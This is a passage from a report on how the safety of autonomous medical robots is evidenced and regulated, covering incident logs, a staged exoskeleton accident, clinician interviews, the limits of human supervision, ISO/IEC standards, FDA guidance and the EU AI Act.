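| Motor commands and measured positions | Did the robot move as its software commanded? | Did a cable-driven instrument lag behind? |
| Decisions and the reasons for them | What was the robot trying to do? | Had it classified the artery as the duct? |
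| Battery and network status | Did it lose power or a connection? | Could it still have called a nurse? |
| Spoken or typed instructions | What had someone asked it to do? | Did a visitor request the drink? |

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard. It has fields for all these kinds of data, but nearly all the fields are optional, presumably because robots have different sensors. The table of fields for the robot's operation requires only the robot's clock time and a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data. A manufacturer could therefore record every required field and still have a log that is useless after an accident.

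### A staged accident

Rose's accident was written to illustrate the method, so the evidence was bound to fit. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test, in which volunteers acted out an accident with a real robot. The robot was a rehabilitation exoskeleton that supports the wearer's arms, although the scene was set in a warehouse. Two other volunteers, who had not seen the script, then investigated the accident.

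In the scene, the wearer, "Paul", argues with a colleague, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Mike claims that Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denies it and goes back to work alone. A box then falls on his face, and he later says that the exoskeleton prevented him from raising his hands to protect himself.

The black box was meant to record 12 values every second. Six covered the electrical activity of the arm muscles and the resulting decisions to activate the elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. On the day, an unplanned fault stopped the box from recording the muscle readings.

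When the box fell, all the recorded values dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had planned a power cut and carried it out safely while Paul was not lifting anything. A broken data connection might also produce zeros, but Paul and the paramedic described a stiff exoskeleton, which fits a loss of power.

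The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggests that he had not, but they could not be confident without the muscle readings. They recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors and a design that does not freeze under load when the power fails. Such a design needs care, because an arm that goes limp might drop the box.

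This was one staged accident with two investigators, so it can't show how often a black box would reveal a cause. It does show that investigators may be able to answer one question from a log but not another because one type of data is missing. A recorder also needs checks, such as a test before each session that every sensor is producing readings.

A robot can also miss an accident if it records data too rarely. If it takes one reading per second, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 20 mm between readings, enough to enter and leave an artery unrecorded. The Therac-25's overdose in Tyler lasted less than a second, so it could also have gone unrecorded at that rate.

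How long a robot keeps its data also matters. The proposed black box overwrites its oldest data when the memory is full, as flight recorders do after 17 to 25 hours. That is long enough for a plane crash, which is noticed immediately, but harm to a patient can take months to appear. In the first Yakima patient, tissue death developed six to eight months after the overdose, and by the time staff recognised her skin reaction as abnormal, they had thrown away equipment that might have helped explain it. A hospital would need to save the log of every treatment for months or years, including those that seemed to go well.

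For learned controllers, the log also has to identify the exact version of the model, its settings and anything stored in memory, because any of these can change the robot's behaviour. It should record each time a safety filter changed a command or a person took over. Investigators who have the original images and the same model can run the images through it again to see whether it repeats the error. This could establish that the model steered towards the artery, but not necessarily why, so the field for "reasons" may have to stay empty for a vision-language-action model.

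### What the databases leave out

A patient's death may appear in a report on a robot even if the robot had nothing to do with it, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident. Other incidents never reach the FDA's database. Manufacturers must by law report serious events they learn about, but surgeons and patients report voluntarily. The data on surgical robots don't show what share of injuries and deaths is reported. If it were one in ten, for example, the recorded rate of one injury or death per 1,200 operations would mean a true rate of about one in 120.

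MAUDE also does not record how often people use a device. For surgery, researchers can estimate the number of operations from other sources. For a hospital cart, they would need the number of trips and probably the number of people it passed. A cart that hit one person in a year may be dangerous if it made 100 trips but very safe if it made a million.

Minor accidents with mobile robots may leave no public record. Winfield and colleagues knew of a shopping-mall security robot that bruised a child's leg only because the national press covered it. In 2020 they found no organisation that specialised in investigating such accidents, and doubted that the English regulators of care homes and workplaces had the expertise to do so.

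Factory robots have a longer record, and some of it may apply to hospital carts. Winfield and colleagues cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents with robots and similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running normally, and many happened while someone was dealing with a fault. In a hospital, a nurse might reach under a stuck cart to free a wheel just as the cart starts to move again. A test that covers only normal deliveries would miss this hazard.

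The most serious limitation of the surgical records as evidence about autonomous robots is that they come mostly from machines that surgeons control directly. Nearly all the surgical robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 were at Level 1, and the reports Alemzadeh and colleagues studied are older. Some of the faults they found would also occur in autonomous robots, because an instrument can break or arc whoever is steering it. But surgeons decided which tube to cut, so a low rate of wrong cuts in the reports mostly reflects their judgement, which an autonomous robot would replace with its own.

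The databases also omit many of the mistakes that people correct in time. If a surgeon sees a robot drifting towards the wrong tube, takes over and finishes the operation without harm, there may be no injury to report and no broken part to return. Designers could learn a lot from that takeover, but unless the robot logged it, only the people in the room know about it.

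## Interviews and surveys: what designers and clinicians rely on

If only the people in the room know about a takeover, researchers have to ask them. Interviews and workshops can show how staff work around a machine and which protections they rely on. These methods provide weaker evidence that the protections work, partly because many interviewees were judging machines that did not exist yet.

### An insulin pump that decides for itself

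A project in an English intensive care unit studied what might happen if infusion pumps became autonomous. A pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the flow of insulin is like a robot, even without an arm, because it senses, decides and acts on the body.

The researchers first examined how nurses give infusions now. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020) describes roughly monthly workshops between September 2018 and May 2019 with clinicians from the unit who had backgrounds in nursing, pharmacy and anaesthesia. The team used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts divide a job into functions, ask how each varies in practice and trace how that variation affects the others. They mapped 38 functions, from ordering a drug to flushing the line.

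The nurses' actual work was less orderly than the few rules an engineer might use to specify it, in which a doctor writes a prescription, a second nurse checks it and the pump delivers the drug on time.

| Simple rule | What nurses sometimes do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Give a drug only after a written prescription | Act on a spoken order, or continue an infusion that is about to run out | The patient cannot wait for the paperwork |
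| Give every drug on time and at the normal rate | Decide which drug goes first, or run one faster | A patient may need 10 to 20 infusions, and some drugs cannot share a line |
| Use only healthy access points | Use one with early signs of infection | Delaying an urgent drug may be worse |
| Have a second nurse check every infusion | Shorten, postpone or skip the check | The second nurse would have to interrupt other work |

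Furniss and colleagues warn that a pump designed to block every drug until a doctor has written a prescription could be disastrous in urgent cases. Such a pump would pass verification, because it meets its specification, but fail validation, because it doesn't meet clinical needs.

The study doesn't show that all of these departures are good for patients. The team chose not to judge them and left ordinary errors out of the analysis, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a skipped check leads to harm. The study also covered only one unit. A designer would still have to work out which departures protect patients and which merely save time.

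The second part of the project, *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022), reports interviews held in 2019 with 26 people: four patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people from regulation and standards. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and used the example of a 68-year-old patient with diabetes and sepsis who needs insulin. At present, a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand before starting the insulin, then adjusts the rate after each blood test. The imagined insulin pump would measure blood sugar continuously and adjust the rate itself within set limits.

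One nurse doubted that automating pump adjustments would save much time. The nurse made them while assessing the patient, so automation would save only seconds and would remove one reason to go to the bedside. The nurse added that experienced staff can sometimes see that a patient is about to get worse before any number changes.

A member of the hospital's education staff asked what the pump would do if it had reached its usual maximum of 4 ml an hour and the patient's blood sugar had not fallen after 15 minutes. It could raise the rate to 6, 8 or 12 ml an hour, or it could call someone. The staff member also listed things that alter blood sugar, including steroids, adrenaline, a change in feeding and the sugar solution some drugs come in.

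A nurse at the bedside may know that a doctor has just started the patient on steroids, but a pump has to get that information from the patient's record. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to those records. In the other hospitals, an autonomous pump could have a perfect algorithm and still lack that information.

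The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* bases the project's recommendations on these findings. They include analysing the hazards of the whole clinical system rather than the device alone, and designing for handovers between clinicians and machines.

### Clinicians and engineers want different protections

People's professions affect which safeguards they ask for. In *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026) interviewed three gynaecologists, two anaesthesiologists, two women's health nurses and three engineers about a robot that exists only as a design. It would enter the uterus through the cervix, navigate using earlier scans and a tiny camera, and either remove a polyp or block the fallopian tubes. The interviews averaged about 20 minutes.

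The clinicians mainly wanted a doctor to supervise the robot throughout. They also wanted it to be simple to use, and the nurses pointed out that patients would still need someone to reassure them. The engineers put more emphasis on safety algorithms, sensors and precise navigation. The two sets of protections suit different problems, because software can react to a millimetre slip before a doctor notices it, while a doctor may realise that the whole procedure is no longer appropriate.

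The experts' support for supervision is less informative than it looks, because the design they saw already included it. In that design, a doctor would approve every irreversible step and could pause or retrieve the robot over a wireless link. The experts may simply have agreed with what they were shown. The researchers also reconstructed the quotations from written notes rather than recordings.

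The doctor would see the inside of the uterus through the robot's own camera, so blood on the lens could mislead the doctor and the software at once, and supervision would not remove this weakness. The wireless link is another shared point of failure, like the hub in the fictional accident with Rose's care robot.

Critical care nurses set similar conditions in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, which asked them about imagined situations such as a robot helping a patient to move. They found these systems acceptable only if staff could verify the AI's output, the robot's functions had clear limits and people kept responsibility. But 92.1% of them had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care, so their answers reflect expectations rather than experience.

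People who assess robots in other industries also expect a human backup. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop in Manchester in September 2024 with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplaces, nuclear sites, railways, shipping, aviation and the environment. Participants discussed what evidence they would want to see for an autonomous inspection robot. Their answers included:

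- guarantees that operators can intervene when necessary
- tests in simulation and in the real world, starting in restricted areas
- evidence about fallback modes as well as normal operation
- measures against foreseeable misuse by operators
- a demonstration that the safety system is independent of the AI.

The participants also recognised that operators of automated systems can lose track of what is happening, and that some robots will have nobody watching them. The published account groups the answers by theme to keep the bodies anonymous, so it doesn't show how many wanted each item. None of the six bodies regulates medical devices. Staff can often keep people away from an inspection robot, whereas a care robot has to work right beside someone.

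The largest of these interview studies, *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), is mostly about software. It draws on 40 interviews with 35 people between 2019 and 2021. They included 17 regulators, seven developers, six clinicians and three healthcare managers, all actively involved with AI in English healthcare. The most common examples were programs that read medical images.

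Macrae analysed the interviews with a framework he had developed from the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Two of its categories explain why human backup can fail. In "invisible automation", people have no good way to find out what a highly automated system is doing. In "hazard masking", the technology hides the danger, as the Therac-25's dose display did. In both cases a person may be present, attentive and authorised to step in, yet see no reason to.

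### Care robots that use foundation models

Published research on care robots gives some idea of the safeguards that developers actually build. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, reviewed robots that use foundation models and called their safety mechanisms "relatively modest". They describe several types:

- **Instructions in the prompt.** The developers tell the model not to give medical advice, or restrict what it may recommend.
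- **Approved sources.** A robot that talked to patients about osteoarthritis had to base its answers on selected hospital information.
- **Fallback replies.** If the software is unsure what someone meant, it gives a safer prepared response.
- **Confirmation and review.** One voice assistant summarised older people's symptoms for a clinician instead of turning them into advice.
- **Separate modules.** Some developers divide the work between several models, such as one for free conversation and another for a memory test.

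Most of these measures control what a robot says rather than how it moves. That is reasonable for now because most of the robots are talking humanoids or tabletop devices, and only a few help with feeding or exercise. These measures would do little to make a robot safe for lifting a patient. Even for speech, instructions in a prompt are a weak protection, as Nakao and Takemoto found when they tested reminders.

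Qiu and colleagues found that few studies systematically report how their robots fail or how staff should intervene when a robot is uncertain, though they give no count. The gap is important because a fallback reply does not replace staff attention. If a patient mentions chest pain and the robot gives a prepared answer, for example, a nurse still needs to hear about it. In one deployment, many of the users' remarks received fallback replies.

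Patients may not be able to act as the backup. Qiu and colleagues describe a comparison in dementia care in which people found a robot harder to use than a smart speaker or a face on a tablet because they had to remember the name that activated it. A spoken stop command would have the same problem if patients had to say the robot's name first.

### What developers and clinicians rely on most

No study has counted how often designers rely on each kind of protection. Judging by what these groups ask for and by the robots on the market, the order is roughly as follows.

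1. **Human supervision.** Clinicians, engineers and regulators all want someone who can step in, and nearly all the surgical robots cleared in the United States keep a surgeon in continuous control.
2. **Conservative design.** Developers keep tasks narrow and use methods they already know how to justify. Some of the people interviewed by Sujan and colleagues suggested locking an algorithm so that it cannot change in use, then training and testing a new version separately.
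3. **Bench testing.** Regulators expect tests in simulation and in restricted areas first, and one of the gynaecologists wanted extensive testing before any clinical use.
4. **Limits on motion.** These include force limits and forbidden regions, and their equivalent in a pump is a maximum dose.
5. **Monitoring.** Developers want to know how their systems behave in hospitals, but they described their present contact with users as sporadic and often limited to times when something has gone wrong.

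In an online forum, a former medical-robotics worker explained the second item by saying that firms have to devise their own case for machine learning and often choose classical methods instead. This is one person's account and is hard to check, but it is consistent with the review by Lee and colleagues, in which few of the cleared surgical robots used machine learning.

The ranking reflects how much people rely on each protection, not how well it works. Engineers can state the conditions under which a limit on a robot's motion will hold, and can sometimes prove that it will, but none of these studies measured how often a human supervisor catches a robot's mistake.

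### How well can people supervise a robot?

Evidence from other kinds of automation suggests supervision may be much weaker than its place at the top of the list implies. Sujan and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task to depend less on people, then leave people to handle the rare cases the machine cannot. Those people have had less practice, must act quickly and may not understand how the situation arose. People are also bad at watching passively for long periods.

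Suppose a surgeon has to step in during one robotic operation in 200 and prevents harm in 95% of those cases. Patients then come to harm in one operation in 4,000. If developers make the robot ten times more reliable, a surgeon who supervises 100 operations a year would have to step in only once in 2,000 operations, or about once in 20 years. If lack of practice reduced the surgeon's success rate to 50%, patients would still come to harm in one operation in 4,000. These figures are invented, but designers would need the real ones to know whether an improvement had made patients safer.

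In the Uber crash, the car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver, who was there to take over, was using a phone. Sujan and colleagues note that some researchers object to blaming a person's "over-reliance" because doing so draws attention away from the wider system, including the decision to give someone such a monotonous job. Hospital staff worried about being blamed in the same way. A nurse imagined facing a coroner after a patient's death and asked, "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?"

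Several interviewees thought alerts would help them stay in control. But intensive care staff may already hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. People exposed to that many respond more slowly or not at all, so they could easily miss an alarm from a robot.

Asking a doctor to approve each important step, as in the gynaecological design, keeps the doctor more involved than passive watching does. But approval can become a habit, as pressing "P" did for the Therac-25's operator. In the English intensive care unit, the second nurse sometimes gave only a quick confirmation when the drug was low-risk and the first nurse was experienced.

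The conflict is greatest for robots at Level 2 and above. A surgeon steering a Level 1 robot is not waiting for something to go wrong, so the long record of those robots is little evidence of how well surgeons would supervise an autonomous one. Short experiments, such as the rabbit operations with about a minute of learned control, are not much better evidence.

Surgeons may well be more attentive than test drivers, since they know the patient and understand what each movement is for. Developers could test this by inserting faults at unpredictable moments in long simulated operations and recording how many the surgeon catches and how quickly. At least some of those faults should come after the robot has worked without error for an hour or more.

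## Standards and regulators' requirements

Before a company can sell a medical robot, it usually has to convince a regulator or certifier that the machine is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators rely heavily on standards, most of which come from two international bodies, ISO and the IEC. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but it is often the simplest way to show that a device complies with the law.

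| Document and edition | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019) | How makers of any medical device find, reduce and monitor risks | How much risk is acceptable |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | How to plan, write, test and maintain medical software | How well a trained model must perform |
| IEC 60601-1 (2005, amended 2012 and 2020) | Electrical, mechanical and other physical hazards of medical electrical equipment | Whether the device makes good clinical decisions |
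| IEC 80601-2-77 (2019, since amended) | Robotically assisted surgical equipment | Robots for other purposes |
| IEC 80601-2-78 (2019, since amended) | Rehabilitation robots, including medical exoskeletons | Artificial limbs, electric wheelchairs and personal care robots |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) | How to describe and assess a device's degree of autonomy | Binding requirements |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | Medical devices |
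| BS/AAMI 34971 (2023) | How to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning | Binding requirements and pass marks |
| TR 108 (Singapore) | Robots in healthcare facilities | Robots in patients' homes |

The parts numbered 80601 belong to the IEC 60601 family. Committees have been revising IEC 62304 and ISO 13482, so a manufacturer has to check which edition its regulator accepts.

### Risk management and software

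Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer estimates the risk from each hazard by combining the severity of the harm with its probability. The manufacturer can split that probability into the chance that a dangerous situation arises and the chance that it then causes harm. If an ultrasound robot presses too hard in one scan in 1,000, and one in 100 of those scans bruises the patient, the probability of a bruise is one in 100,000 per scan.

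The manufacturer then compares the risk with its own limit, which ISO 14971 requires it to set but gives no figure for. One company might accept one bruise in every 100,000 scans and another only one in a million, and both could conform to the standard. A committee could hardly choose one figure for all devices, because the standard covers everything from thermometers to pacemakers.

If the risk is too high, the manufacturer must consider, in this order, a safer design, protective measures such as a clutch or an alarm, and warnings and training. A note in the manual that frail patients need less force therefore cannot replace a clutch where a clutch is practicable. When nobody can estimate a probability, as with many learned components, the manufacturer must list the possible consequences and base its assessment on them.

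IEC 62304 is stricter about software. It has three safety classes based on the worst injury a failure could contribute to: Class A for none, Class B for non-serious injury and Class C for serious injury or death. When assigning the class, the manufacturer assumes the software will fail. A protection outside the software, such as a mechanical clutch, can justify a lower class.

For Class C software, developers must document the detailed design of every unit and verify it. When the code is hand-written, a reviewer can read this design line by line. The developers of a neural network can document the training program, the layers and every version, but a reviewer still can't learn from the file why the network mistakes an artery for a duct.

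A foundation model from another company would probably count as "software of unknown provenance", the standard's term for components without adequate development records. The robot's manufacturer must specify what it needs the component to do and, for the higher safety classes, review any published list of its known faults. These requirements work tolerably well for an operating system, but a list of a language model's known faults could never include every instruction that leads to a bad plan.

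### Physical hazards

A central rule of IEC 60601-1 requires equipment to remain safe when any single fault occurs. The rule suits faults such as a broken wire or a stuck brake, but it is less useful when a vision model and a robotic arm are each within specification and their errors add up to put a blade inside a blood vessel.

The standard also requires manufacturers to identify a device's "essential performance", meaning clinical functions whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer again sets the limits for these functions. For a gripper that holds a bleeding vessel closed, keeping its grip would surely qualify as essential performance.

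According to an FDA record reproduced by Innolitics, the Senhance surgical robot complies with IEC 60601-1 and with the parts on electromagnetic disturbances and endoscopic equipment. The electromagnetic tests matter because interference could disturb a robot's motors. None of these tests assesses decisions about where to cut, but on Senhance the surgeon makes those decisions.

The robot-specific parts are organised by clinical purpose. Surgical and rehabilitation robots have their own parts, but ultrasound robots do not, so their makers have to combine the general standard with one for ordinary ultrasound equipment. A separate standard for closed-loop controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, covers pumps that set their own flow. The FDA makes non-binding recommendations for similar devices in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023).

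The standard that applies to a robot sometimes depends on its intended use. An exoskeleton that helps healthy older people climb stairs comes under ISO 13482. If the manufacturer sells it for stroke rehabilitation, it comes under IEC 80601-2-78 and medical-device law, even though the motors and the risk of a fall may be identical.

ISO 13482 includes a clause on hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions, which a checklist for autonomous robots would need. But the 2014 edition predates language-model planners by years, and the standard excludes medical devices, where a wrong decision can do the most damage.

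### Autonomy and machine learning

In 2015, the standards had no agreed definition of "degree of autonomy", as Ortho Spine News' *Unofficial comments on FDA's RASD discussion paper* pointed out. A joint working group was already drafting a technical report on the subject, which became IEC TR 60601-4-1. The report gives manufacturers a vocabulary for describing how a task is divided between person and machine. But as a technical report, it offers only guidance and sets no requirements that a robot could fail to meet.

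BS/AAMI 34971 is also guidance. It keeps the process in ISO 14971 and adds examples of what can go wrong with machine learning, such as biased data, users who trust the output too much and systems that continue to learn. A team that had overlooked distribution shift might well notice it by reading the guide, but would still have to decide how much shift its robot can tolerate.

Singapore's TR 108 covers robots based on where they work rather than what they do, which makes sense for a hospital where carts, cleaning machines and patients share a corridor. It is a technical reference, a provisional document that industry tries out before Singapore's standards body decides whether to make it a full standard.

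### The FDA's draft guidance on surgical robots

The FDA has long treated surgical robots as tools that a surgeon controls. In a discussion paper, the FDA (2015) called them "robotically-assisted surgical devices" rather than robots. The definition of a robot it used required a degree of autonomy, and it reasoned that the machines then on the market for keyhole surgery only followed the surgeon.

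The draft guidance of September 2026 keeps the term and the emphasis on control. According to Medmarc, it appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre, 34 years after a surgical robot was first used in a hip replacement in the United States. It covers teleoperated systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes certain catheter systems. It also excludes autonomous and remotely operated robots, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them.

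A surgeon supervises the bone-milling robot but does not teleoperate it, so it seems to fit only one of the two parts of Medmarc's description.

The draft recommends both clinical and non-clinical tests. Kelly reports that it covers system stability, visualisation, wireless technology and labelling. It also covers the delay between command and movement. Widening the draft's scope would not be enough to cover autonomous robots, because the criteria for delay would also have to change. In a teleoperated robot, delay makes the instrument lag behind the surgeon's hand. An autonomous robot may instead act on an image that is half a second old, and an instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 10 mm in that time. Engineers therefore need to measure the delay from image to movement rather than from command to movement.

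According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align it with other FDA guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation. The FDA has separate guidance on cybersecurity, which may explain some of the concern about overlap. For learned controllers, the request about simulation is the most important, because developers need to know how much weight the FDA will give simulated operations.

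*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 include finishing the guidance, issuing final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their lifetime, and issuing a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

The FDA is at an earlier stage with autonomous robots. It scheduled a public workshop for 2–3 December 2026 to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about robots with autonomous or remote capabilities. The workshop is meant to deepen the agency's understanding, according to the announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026). Topics include terminology, technical considerations, benefits and risks, and future policy, according to Medmarc.

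Slides from an FDA presentation in August 2026 define autonomous medical devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention". The examples include surgical robots, insulin pumps, implanted heart devices and software that helps to identify abnormalities in images. A single checklist for all of these would contain little that is specific to any of them.

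Medmarc reports that the US health research agency ARPA-H will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for projects that include autonomous robots for treating strokes. The robots' developers will have to design tests before the FDA has said which tests it expects.

### Generative AI and the two-axis framework

A robot with a language-model planner also raises questions that the FDA explored in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper is neither guidance nor policy and sets no current expectations.

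Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA proposal to judge risk on two axes. One is the device's activity, from giving information to acting entirely by itself. The other is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. This improves on using levels of autonomy alone, which are a poor guide to danger. A planner that sends a robot to fetch a blanket and one that chooses when to cut a duct might be equally autonomous, but the second would rank far higher on consequences.

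The two axes do not yet determine which tests a device must pass. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that it is unclear how the framework relates to the existing US device classes, which run from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk).

The FDA also doubts that developers can test every input to a device that accepts open-ended instructions. It is considering a "competency assessment" modelled on the way doctors qualify. Benchmark tests would first measure the device's clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to generalise. Systems that plan and carry out several steps would need additional tests of that ability, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). The developer would then confirm the device's performance in real or clinically representative conditions.

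A robot's competency test would have to include physical tasks that no examiner would think of setting a doctor. A medical exam can be short because examiners assume a lot about anyone who takes it, such as the ability to tell a heavy box from a light one. They can't assume the same of models, which had trouble with a simple weight limit in the tests by Jindal and colleagues.

Clinical confirmation is harder for robots too. Mondaq describes one option, shadow deployment, in which a device processes real cases but nobody acts on its output. This suits software that drafts a report. But a surgical controller in shadow mode would encounter only the situations that the surgeon's movements produce, so it would never have to recover from its own mistakes, which is where imitation learning is weakest.

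The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Mintz's examples of monitoring include repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. Early mistakes may be easy to correct in software that suggests wording, but the first evidence of a problem with a robot may be an injury. Accepting more uncertainty before approval therefore makes sense only where staff can catch errors or the harm is minor.

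It also requires effective monitoring. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track the performance of AI-enabled devices in US hospitals. It will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results in an online tool. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices, but hospitals told ECRI they lacked a consistent way to know whether their AI tools were working as intended.

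### Approving changes in advance

Developers of a device that uses machine learning will usually want to retrain it after approval. Requiring a full review of every new version might leave known faults in use for months, but without any further review, the version used on patients could differ greatly from the one the regulator assessed.

The FDA's compromise is a "predetermined change control plan". In 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices. A plan has three parts: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

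For example, the maker of an ultrasound robot might plan to retrain its vision model on images from more hospitals. The plan would specify where the images may come from, how to keep test patients out of the training data and what accuracy the new model must reach. It would also explain how to install the update and what to do if the new model performs badly. The maker would probably need to submit a new application to let the robot scan a different organ.

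A weak test can undermine a plan for updating a surgical controller. Suppose each new version must succeed on 30 removed organs in a row. A version that fails on one organ in ten on average has about a 4% chance of passing (0.9³⁰). If the company tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 35%. A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, or require the company to report each failed version and pass a stricter test after each failure.

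Reusing test data creates a similar problem, even when only one version is tested at a time. Developers who see the results learn what the test contains, and later versions may score higher on the test without performing better on patients.

A plan is easiest to apply when the manufacturer controls the changes. The company behind a foundation model may alter it without the robot maker's involvement, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes in its article on the August discussion paper. The FDA is considering a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information for use in reviews. The robot maker would still have to demonstrate that its device was safe and effective, possibly without seeing that information. It could reduce the risk of unexpected changes by fixing the model's version in its contract, but it would then also have to wait for corrections.

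### The European Union

The European Union regulates medical robots under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. The manufacturer assigns its device to a risk class. For most robots, a "notified body", an independent organisation designated by a member state, then assesses the evidence.

Rule 22 of the regulation is particularly important for autonomy. It puts a therapeutic device in the highest class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient, as in closed-loop systems. An autonomous insulin pump meets this condition. A robot that identifies the cystic duct and then clips it might also meet it, but its maker could argue that recognising a duct is not a diagnosis.

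The regulation's first annex is probably the nearest thing in European law to a comprehensive checklist. Its general requirements cover infection, electrical safety, software, labelling and much else. But it also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and deciding whether they have done so requires a difficult judgement.

The AI Act adds duties for AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The act classes this AI as high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A hand-programmed robot may therefore be exempt from these duties even if it is more dangerous than one that uses machine learning.

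The act requires that, where appropriate, a person can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". It does not define that state for each kind of robot, so the designer has to decide whether it means stopping or, for a gripper on a bleeding vessel, keeping its grip.

Hospitals must also keep logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. A hospital that deleted them at six months could lose the evidence of an injury that appeared as slowly as the first Therac-25 injury in Yakima.

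The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to begin in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Products already on sale when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing how the AI Act applies to medical devices, so the 2028 date may change again.

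The two European laws also treat planned updates differently. Under the AI Act, a change that the provider specified at the first assessment is not a substantial modification. The Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, has no equivalent provision, so a notified body may still have to review the change.

### Which documents cover which architectures?

In the table below, "specific" means that a document deals with problems particular to that way of making decisions, and "general" means that it can apply but doesn't single out those problems. The ratings are judgements based on each document's scope.

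| Document | Hand-programmed | Labelled data | Imitation or reinforcement learning | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | General | General | General | General |
| IEC 62304 | Specific | General | General | General |
| IEC 60601-1 and its robot parts | General | General | General | General |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | General | General | General | General |
| ISO 13482, for non-medical robots | General | General | General | General |
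| BS/AAMI 34971 | Outside | Specific | General | General |
| FDA draft on surgical robots | General, if a surgeon is in control | General, if a surgeon is in control | Outside, if the controller acts autonomously | Outside, if the controller acts autonomously |
| FDA guidance on AI change plans | Outside | Specific | General | General |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Outside | Outside | Outside | Specific, but not policy |
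| EU Medical Device Regulation | General | General | General | General |
| EU AI Act | Outside | Specific | General | General |

The column for imitation and reinforcement learning has no "specific" entry. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer would have to address compounding errors or a badly chosen reward if its team thought of them. But none of these documents appears to require testing from deliberately disturbed starting points or measuring harm separately from the reward. Most guidance on machine learning is written for models that read an image and give an answer, as most authorised AI devices do.

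A committee could fill that gap with a supplement on learned controllers, but the manufacturer would still choose the acceptable failure rate and which conditions to test.

### Divided responsibility

Several parties share responsibility for a robot, and each has its own rules. Suppose a ward robot gives a thin drink to a stroke patient who cannot swallow safely. One company built the arm and tested its force. Another developed the language model and, like Google DeepMind, told users not to rely on it for safety-critical work. The hospital decided whether the robot's planner could read the patient's record, and a nurse decided to leave the robot unattended. All four might have followed every rule that applied to them without anyone checking that the swallowing restriction reached the planner.

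A single checklist would need an item for a robot's connection to the hospital's records system and an authority that could enforce it. A device regulator can require the manufacturer to analyse the connection and give instructions for it, but the regulator does not run the records system. It also would not normally oversee a linen cart, which is usually not a medical device.

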